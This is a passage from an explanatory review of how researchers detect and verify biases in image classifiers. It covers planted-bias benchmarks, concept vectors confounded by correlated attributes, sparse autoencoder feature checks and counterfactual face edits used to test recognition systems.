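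| Target and attribute | Generated images: with / without | Real images: with / without |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Teacher, classroom (CLIP) | 0.22 / 0.17 | 0.25 / 0.23 |
| Pedestrian, crosswalk (YOLOv8) | 0.54 / 0.33 | 0.49 / 0.07 |

The pedestrian result is alarming because a car must also detect people who cross elsewhere. But the comparison uses different photographs, not edited versions of the same ones. People on crosswalks may be closer to the camera or less hidden by parked cars, and either could account for part of the gap. The difference for teachers shrinks to 0.02 in real photographs, and it may not be a bias, since a classroom is reasonable evidence that an adult there is a teacher. Li and colleagues leave that judgement to whoever uses the model.

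### Did anyone really not suspect it?

SAIA comes closest to what the engineer needs, because it can propose an attribute and test it without a list of candidates. But it is told in its instructions that the classifier has a bias and that its task is to find the cause. The instructions list settings, demographics, lighting and camera angle as possibilities, and their two worked examples are a preference for white dogs and for surfboards on a beach. The benchmark's planted attributes include colour and beach settings. These hints put SAIA in a better position than the participants in Adebayo and colleagues' study who had no warning.

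All 130 models also had a planted reliance, so the benchmark cannot measure how often an agent reports a bias in a model that has none. Such false alarms turned out to be one of the main problems with attribution maps.

SAIA did worse at finding biases that run against stereotype, such as an apron detector that responds more strongly to aprons on men. Li and colleagues suggest that the language model's priors limit which hypotheses it generates. This seriously limits discovery, because a model trained on human writing is likely to miss the biases that people don't suspect. Li and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Newer language models would probably do better, but they are trained on much the same writing.

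Planted biases can also be stronger and easier to describe than natural ones. Adebayo and colleagues kept only networks that changed their answer at least 85% of the time, but a natural shortcut may affect the output far less. Li and colleagues defined most of their planted attributes by a short phrase, such as "a red bus", but a shortcut that a network learns by itself may not fit a short phrase. The clinicians and engineers who examined StylEx's images could not put some of the attributes into words, although the classifier responded to them.

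Natural biases aren't always harder to find than planted ones. A planted tag affects one class, whereas a natural habit such as padding photographs with sky can affect thousands of pictures across a dataset. But planted tests probably make methods that produce words look better than they are. A failure on a planted test is more informative than a success, because maps that can't reveal a blur that controls a network's output are unlikely to reveal a faint one that only influences it.

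The methods published in 2026 need less human help, but their tests do not show whether they can find a bias nobody suspected. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) searches a trained model's concept directions for unknown shortcuts, without using bias labels. Suppressing the directions it finds substantially improves worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA. Researchers have known about the biases in both datasets for years, so success there is a sensible minimum requirement but not a discovery. The same applies to the freight cars and hummingbirds in Chen and colleagues' concept circuits.

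*SPELUNKA* (2026) uses captions and a language model to search for unexpected associations in models that match images with text. It needs no labelled groups or manual inspection, and it often beats other methods at finding attributes that predict which images a model will retrieve. But because of confounding, an attribute can predict retrieval without causing it.

For text, *UNMASK* (2026) goes further towards combining discovery with a causal test. A language model reads batches of training examples without their labels and proposes recurring patterns that the task does not logically require. It writes each pattern as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any text. A second language model later produces edited versions of the texts. The code settles whether a text contains the pattern, but images have no equally simple check for a snowy background, let alone for an attribute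 without a name.

A convincing test would not tell the investigators whether there was anything to find. One team would train several hundred networks on realistic data, some with no planted bias and others with one or several. The biases would vary in strength, and some, like blur, would be hard to see or name. They should come from the way the data was collected, such as a difference between two hospitals, and not only from a sticker in the corner. Other teams would audit the networks using maps, concepts, errors or an agent, while a control group would have only the pictures and the outputs. Since the networks would also pick up biases that nobody had planted, the organisers would have to test every unexpected report by an intervention before calling it a false alarm.

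The same teams could then audit an ordinary network whose biases nobody knows. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population from the sizes of two separate catches and the number of animals caught both times. The same calculation would give a rough estimate of the total number of biases, and so of how many the teams missed. If one team found 12 confirmed biases and another found 10, with 6 in common, the estimated total would be $12 \times 10 / 6 = 20$. The teams would have found 16 between them and missed about 4. The true number missed would probably be higher, because both audits would tend to find the easiest biases.

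## Does a named concept or an edited image isolate the cause?

When a method proposes lipstick as the cause of a bias, researchers still have to rule out the attributes that usually accompany lipstick. In celebrity photographs, people who wear lipstick also tend to smile, wear other makeup and have no beard. A concept vector or an image generator that learned "lipstick" from such photographs may have learned some of these attributes too.

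### How a concept vector picks up a companion

Take a layer with only two activations. One is 1 for faces with lipstick and 0 for the rest, and the other does the same for smiles. Suppose half the people wear lipstick, and that 80% of them are smiling, compared with 40% of the others. A simple way to get a concept vector for lipstick is to subtract the average activations without it from the average activations with it:

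$$v = (1,\ 0.8) - (0,\ 0.4) = (1,\ 0.4)$$

Suppose the classifier's score is just the smile activation, so lipstick has no effect. Moving along $v$, scaled to length 1, still raises the score at a rate of $0.4/\sqrt{1.16} \approx 0.37$ for every face, so lipstick gets the maximum TCAV score of 1.

The original version of TCAV trains a linear classifier instead of subtracting averages. That would solve the problem here, because the lipstick activation separates the two sets perfectly. Real activations are noisier, so the classifier also uses the smile as evidence. If the lipstick activation had noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard linear rule (Fisher's discriminant) would give the smile half as much weight as lipstick. With a standard deviation of 1, it would give the smile twice as much weight as lipstick.

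*Explaining Explainability* (2024) calls such vectors entangled and warns that a TCAV score for one concept then includes the effect of the other. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) points out that both ways of fitting a vector ignore all other concepts. Comparing vectors can reveal the problem. In this example, the smile vector is (0.42, 1), and its cosine similarity to the lipstick vector is 0.70, although the two activations are at right angles. But this works only if someone has thought to compute a vector for smiling. Making smiles equally common in both sets, as Denton and colleagues did for makeup, also requires someone to think of smiling first.

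In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) demonstrated the problem on a skin-cancer network. They pasted a microscope lens into test photographs, more often for melanomas than for other lesions. The training images did not contain the lens, so the network could not have learned to treat it as a sign of cancer. Yet as the correlation between lens and melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94, a linear classifier trained on the activations assigned the lens up to 12% of the total importance. Concept vectors assigned it substantial importance throughout.

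The proposed alternative, ICON, analyzes all the concepts and the diagnosis together. It measures how much of the variation in a layer each one explains, given the others, and how much remains unexplained. For the network trained without the lens, ICON attributed less than 1% of the variation in the last two layers to the lens. Across ten networks trained with the lens on progressively more melanoma images, the lens's share of the variation at the output rose from about 0 to 43%.

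This is a clear improvement, but ICON still relies on observed activations. When two concepts explain the same variation, ICON attributes it to the stronger one, so it could miss a weaker concept that the network really uses. Because ICON also treats the diagnosis as a competing explanation, it might attribute very little to a shortcut that predicts the diagnosis almost perfectly.

### Using the labels to clean the concepts

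Bahadori and Heckerman (2021), in *Debiasing Concept-Based Explanations with Causal Analysis*, propose a correction for a different kind of confounding. Suppose bad lighting changes a photograph of a bird and also misleads the person who records the bird's colours. They split the recorded concept $c$ into a part $d$ that depends on the species $y$ and a part that depends on a hidden confounder $u$:

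$$c = d + h(u), \qquad \mathbb{E}[c \mid y] = \mathbb{E}[d \mid y] + \mathbb{E}[h(u)]$$

If the lighting is unrelated to the species, the last term is the same for every species. The correction therefore replaces each picture's annotation with the average for its species, then trains a network to predict those averages from the pictures. This borrows from instrumental variables, a method economists use to isolate the part of a variable that a hidden confounder does not affect. Bahadori and Heckerman say that TCAV can use the averages in the same way.

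The test used 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, annotated for 312 concepts. In one photograph of a pelagic cormorant, reflections had led the annotator to record a green back with full certainty. The average value of that label for the species was 0.12, and the corrected network predicted 0.11 for the photograph. With the correction, a network that identifies birds from its predicted concepts included the right species in its top five guesses for 49.3% of pictures, up from 39.5%.

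The correction depends on the confounder being unrelated to the label, but lipstick and smiling are related. In the two-activation example, two thirds of smiling faces have lipstick, compared with a quarter of the others. The correction would replace every smiling face's lipstick annotation with 0.67 and every other face's with 0.25, so the annotation would only show whether the face is smiling. Averaging works for birds because 200 species have many different combinations of colours, and because the light on a particular day is only weakly related to the species.

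### Names that come from CLIP

Several methods name concepts using CLIP, so they inherit its associations. Yasser and colleagues found that CLIP often labels female doctors as nurses. If a neuron in another network responded to women in white coats, a search with CLIP could easily name it "nurse". An auditor would probably accept "nurse" as a valid concept for a picture of a hospital and miss that the neuron responds to gender.

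CLIP also recognises the same attribute better in some groups than in others. *Counterface* (Ramesh, Hooda and colleagues, 2026) tested it on generated faces, with 75 that had the attribute and 75 that did not for each demographic group. For smiles, its AUC was 0.864 for East Asian men and 0.615 for East Asian women. For red lipstick, it was 0.898 for East Asian men and 0.740 for Black women. For red hair, it was at least 0.92 in every group. Some of these differences may come from the generated faces. But an auditor who used CLIP to sort photographs by expression would make many more mistakes for some groups, and could then blame those mistakes on the smile classifier.

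### Testing sparse features by changing them

Researchers usually name the features of a sparse autoencoder after the images or patches where they are most active. In a vision transformer these names can mislead, because attention moves information between patches. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (Han, Kim and Kwak, 2025) describes a CLIP feature, named "Despair", that was most active on a patch of background. Tracing its activation back to the pixels led to spilled pills, but the feature responded only when the picture also contained a frowning face.

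Han and colleagues checked the first 100 features in each layer by eye and found that such mismatches were rare in the early layers but reached about 14% in layer 22. To test their maps, they started with a blank image and inserted the patches that the map ranked highest. This restored a feature's activation better than inserting the patches where the feature had been most active. The test does intervene on patches, but the maps come from attribution methods, so they can't separate attributes that share a patch any better than other heatmaps can.

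Even a well-named feature may matter little to the output. Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a network to recognise 70 families of aircraft and chose eight features that seemed to represent things like landing gear and cabin windows. For the 50 patches where each feature was most active, Sharma either suppressed the feature or blurred the picture there:

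| Change | Average fall in the correct class's score | Predictions changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Suppress the feature at that patch | 0.007 | 0% |
| Suppress it everywhere in the picture | 0.098 | 0% |
| Blur that patch | 0.478 | 1.5% |
| Blur the patch and its neighbours | 4.503 | 22.0% |
| Blur a random region of the same kind | 1.074 | 4.5% |

So the features identified parts of the picture that mattered, but no single feature was decisive. Blurring an area removes everything in it, while suppressing one feature leaves any other features that represent landing gear intact. Marks and colleagues got a much larger effect from their biography classifier by deleting 55 features together. Sharma's result is therefore weak evidence that the network ignores landing gear, though it counts against the claim that one particular feature explains a prediction.

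A learned feature can also fail to respond to what it seems to represent. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, built a toy network in which the true features were known and trained sparse autoencoders to recover them. A feature usually counts as recovered if the learned direction has a cosine similarity of at least 0.90 to the true one. In a good autoencoder, all 22 features passed this test, but two learned features with similarities above 0.999 never became active when the true feature was present.

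The toy network saved space by storing pairs of features in opposite directions along one line. The autoencoder learned only one feature per line, and because its features can't be negative, that feature responded to one member of the pair and never to the other. Suppressing the feature had no effect on the second member, because the feature was already at zero there, but pushing it negative changed the second member strongly. An auditor who only suppressed features would wrongly conclude that the feature had no influence on the second member, and could avoid this mistake by first checking whether the feature is ever active for that member.

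Bal's abstract reports that up to 77% of the features that passed the similarity test in a poor autoencoder were inert. But that figure is 17 of all 22 best matches, and Bal identifies only one of those 17 as having passed. In a more carefully controlled rerun, 3 of the 18 features that passed were inert. In GPT-2, a real but small language model, 7 of 83 concepts passed a looser test, and one of those 7 was inert. The problem clearly exists, but these counts are too small to estimate how common it is.

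Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, explain why observing activations is not enough to isolate a cause. Suppose, as the most extreme form of the lipstick problem, that two features always have the same value and the output equals the second. A regression of the output on the first feature gives a slope of 1, but changing only the first feature has no effect. More generally, if an intervention moves the activations in a direction in which they never varied, the observations are compatible with an effect of any size.

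With access to the network, one can calculate the slope of the output directly. Guo and colleagues estimate the average effect of changing the activations $H$ by $\Delta(H)$ as

$$\alpha(\Delta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(H)^{\top} \nabla F(H)\big]$$

where $F$ is the output. They compared this with a regression on four language models, by removing one feature at a time and looking at removals that had some effect. The gradient predicted whether the output would rise or fall in 91% to 97% of cases, and the regression in 17% to 35%. The regression's figures are worse than a coin toss partly because a prediction of no change counted as wrong. For very large changes, the gradient became unreliable too.

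In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) investigate what a feature represents by turning it up or down and decoding the changed activations into a picture. One feature was active for birds with pale tail feathers, but in the same photographs it could also have been responding to the tail's position or to flight. When the researchers turned it up, the tail became whiter.

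The researchers tested whether such pictures help by asking an AI model which of two new photographs would activate a feature more. The model saw examples with high and low activation, either alone or with the decoded pictures. The decoded pictures raised its accuracy in seven of eight settings, by 0.4 to 1.8 points, including a rise from 73.0% to 74.8% on one collection of bird photographs. The idea is good but the gains are small, perhaps because the interventions were imprecise. Turning a feature of individual patches up or down moved it in the intended direction only 64.4% of the time, as measured from the decoded picture. The decoder also learned from photographs, so it may itself add things that often appear alongside the feature.

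### When an edit changes several attributes

An image generator, like a concept vector, can mix a concept with features that often appear alongside it. If its direction for lipstick is (1, 0.4), where the second coordinate represents smiling, then adding lipstick also adds a slight smile. A classifier that ignored lipstick but responded to smiles would give the edited faces higher scores, so the estimated causal concept effect of lipstick would be wrong even though the images themselves were edited. SAIA, the agent that generates its own test images, has the same problem.

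Ramesh and colleagues tried to filter out bad edits. Their dataset, CounterFace, is for testing face recognition systems, which decide whether two photographs show the same person. An edit has to pass three tests:

- **Validity.** The face looks natural and still seems to belong to the same person.
- **Correctness.** The intended attribute has changed.
- **Specificity.** Every other attribute on the list is the same as before. If $a_x$ lists the attributes of face $x$, and $g_i$ is the edit that changes attribute $i$, then $a_{g_i(x)}[j] = a_x[j]$ for all $j \neq i$.

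The researchers generated 900 faces for each of eight demographic groups and tried to change 20 attributes on each face, giving 144,000 candidate pairs. One set of models screened for distortions, and vision-language models checked the attributes. The researchers allowed an exception to the third test for closely related attributes. They filtered the candidates for each combination of group and attribute until they had 75 good pairs.

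Of the 26,733 pairs that passed the first two tests, meaning the edit looked natural and made the intended change, only 11,821 also passed the third. In the other 56%, something else on the list had changed too. The failure rate for all 144,000 candidates is unknown because the filter stopped once it had enough pairs. The share that passed all three tests averaged 86% for glasses and 38% for heavy makeup. Red lipstick passed 95% of the time on Indian women but only 37% of the time on Indian men. The generator's training data probably included few men with lipstick, though the models that checked the pictures may also have been less accurate on them.

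The filter misses some bad pairs. Ramesh and colleagues showed a sample of pairs to about three people each. They report that, of the pairs the filter had kept, up to 84% met the requirements according to at least one person, but only 63% did according to a majority. The filter also ignores anything outside its 20 attributes, such as nose shape. For the skin tone of East Asian women, the best attribute checker agreed with people less than half the time.

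When the researchers kept the pairs that failed the third test, which checks specificity, the recognition systems made more errors for most combinations, especially with facial hair and items that cover the face. They attribute this to confounding. That is likely, but edits that also change other attributes may be stronger, which would make a face harder to recognise even without confounding.

With the filtered pairs, Amazon's Rekognition failed to match 24% of East Asian men after an edit added or removed a thick beard, compared with 2.7% of White men and no Black men. Each figure is an experimental estimate of the effect of changing a beard within one group, but the comparison between groups is observational because the edits didn't change anyone's race. The groups contain different generated people, and the beards may have looked more natural in some groups than in others.

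### Asking people what changed

An image generator set to produce "darker skin" or "longer hair" may not make the change the researcher intended. Guha Balakrishnan and colleagues addressed this in *Towards Causal Benchmarking of Bias in Face Analysis Algorithms* (2020) by having people rate the generated faces. They made series of matched faces that varied in attributes such as skin tone and hair length, and used the ratings to guide the edits and to measure bias in classifiers that predict gender. According to Ramesh and colleagues, this took about 520,000 ratings at 1.2 cents each, or about $6,000 in total.

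An ordinary audit, which compared error rates on existing photographs, suggested biases related to gender and skin colour. The experiment with matched faces instead found effects of gender, hair length, age and facial hair. If many of the dark-skinned women in the original test also had short hair, someone who tried to repair the classifier by adding more photographs of dark-skinned people might have been working on the wrong attribute.

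Hao Liang, Pietro Perona and Balakrishnan extended the approach to face recognition in *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* (2023). They measured the algorithm's errors against people's judgments of whether two generated faces seemed to show the same person, because an edit can change a face so much that failing to match it is correct. The three recognition models they tested were less accurate for Black and East Asian faces.

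Human ratings are the best available check on an edit, but raters report only what the questions ask about and may miss a faint texture that a network can detect. They can also share the bias under investigation. If raters tend to see a smile on any face with lipstick, they will report that adding lipstick changed the expression even when it didn't. A classifier trained on labels from similar people could have learned the same bias.

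Different sets of edited faces can also give conflicting results. Ramesh and colleagues ran ArcFace, an open-source recognition model, on the faces from the 2023 experiment. For changes in smiling, it did worst on Black women, failing to match 50% of the pairs. On CounterFace, it made far fewer such errors for Black women than for other groups. They point out that the 2023 faces have fewer controls for other attributes, but the two sets also contain different people and different edits. At least one set is misleading about how well ArcFace handles changes in smiling for Black women, and we can't tell which from the error rates alone.

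### Can anyone change only race or sex?

Better generators would not answer an objection from the legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann. In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking About Detecting Racial Discrimination* (2019), she argues that the usual test for discrimination misunderstands race. The test compares what happened to a person with what would have happened if only their race had been different, as though race were a treatment that one could give or withhold. But race is a social category that gets its meaning from things such as where people live, how others have treated them and what others assume about them. It is doubtful that changing only a person's skin changes their race, and changing all of these things as well leaves very little of "everything else" equal.

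In *What's Sex Got to Do with Fair Machine Learning?* (2020), Hu and Kohler-Hausmann make a related argument about causal diagrams that treat sex as a cause of features such as hair length or choice of career. They argue that some of these features partly make up what it is to be a man or a woman in a given society. On this view, those features are part of the category rather than effects of it, so one can't change the category while keeping them fixed. Dash and colleagues need this kind of diagram to decide which attributes should change in an edited face.

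Those who run tests with edited images can reply that a classifier receives only pixels, which contain cues that people associate with race or sex, such as skin tone and hair length. Whatever race is, one can change the brightness of the skin in a photograph and see whether the score changes. The résumé experiment likewise changed only a name that readers would associate with a gender, not the applicant's gender itself.

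This is a good defence of the experiments, but it limits what they can show. An effect of skin tone is evidence about skin tone, and calling it an effect of race requires a further argument. Finding no effect of skin tone proves even less, because the classifier might respond to hair texture or eye shape. Someone also has to choose which cues to change, and that choice depends on a view of what race is and which differences in treatment are unfair. A test with edited faces also covers only what happens after the picture reaches the model, so it can't detect, for example, whether the police search for some people's faces more often than others'.

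The concession is largest where people can't see the cues. When a generator changes the recorded race in a chest X-ray, no radiologist can confirm that it changed only what it should have. For faces, it is safest to edit only visible characteristics, as Denton and colleagues do, and to describe the results in those terms. An auditor who also wants to know about race could then change several cues together and report which ones.

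### Checks before saying that a model uses an attribute

For lipstick, the following checks would support such a claim:

| Check | What a positive result supports | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Find the concept vector from examples in which known companions are equally common | The vector represents lipstick and not those companions | Companions that nobody recorded |
| Confirm that the vector or feature responds to lipstick, and not to the companions alone | The name fits | Whether the output depends on it |
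| Suppress it, and suppress a random feature for comparison | The network uses whatever it represents | Other features with the same information; a wrong name |
| Edit the lipstick, and have people check the rest of the face | The output responds to the edit | Changes that people don't notice or that nobody asks about |
| Edit each companion and leave the lipstick alone | How much of the effect a stray change in the companion could explain | Companions that nobody tested |
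| Repeat the test with real photographs or another kind of edit | The effect does not come from one generator | Flaws that both methods share |

The last three checks are enough to conclude that the output depends on lipstick. Concluding that a particular feature is responsible also requires the first three checks and a better test than suppression alone. That test is to make the lipstick edit while holding the feature at its original value, which should shrink the edit's effect. If it doesn't, lipstick is affecting the output through something other than that feature.

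An auditor could run the lipstick test without a generator by photographing the same people four times, smiling and not smiling, with and without lipstick. Suppose the average scores were:

| | No lipstick | Lipstick |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Not smiling** | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| **Smiling** | 0.70 | 0.92 |

Lipstick would then add about 0.2 whether or not the person was smiling, and the correlation between lipstick and smiling in celebrity photographs would no longer confound the result. Someone would still have to check that people held their mouths the same way with and without lipstick. Ramesh and colleagues consider such photographs too expensive to collect at scale, but a few dozen people would be enough to detect an effect of this size. For skin tone or face shape, auditors have little choice but to edit the picture.
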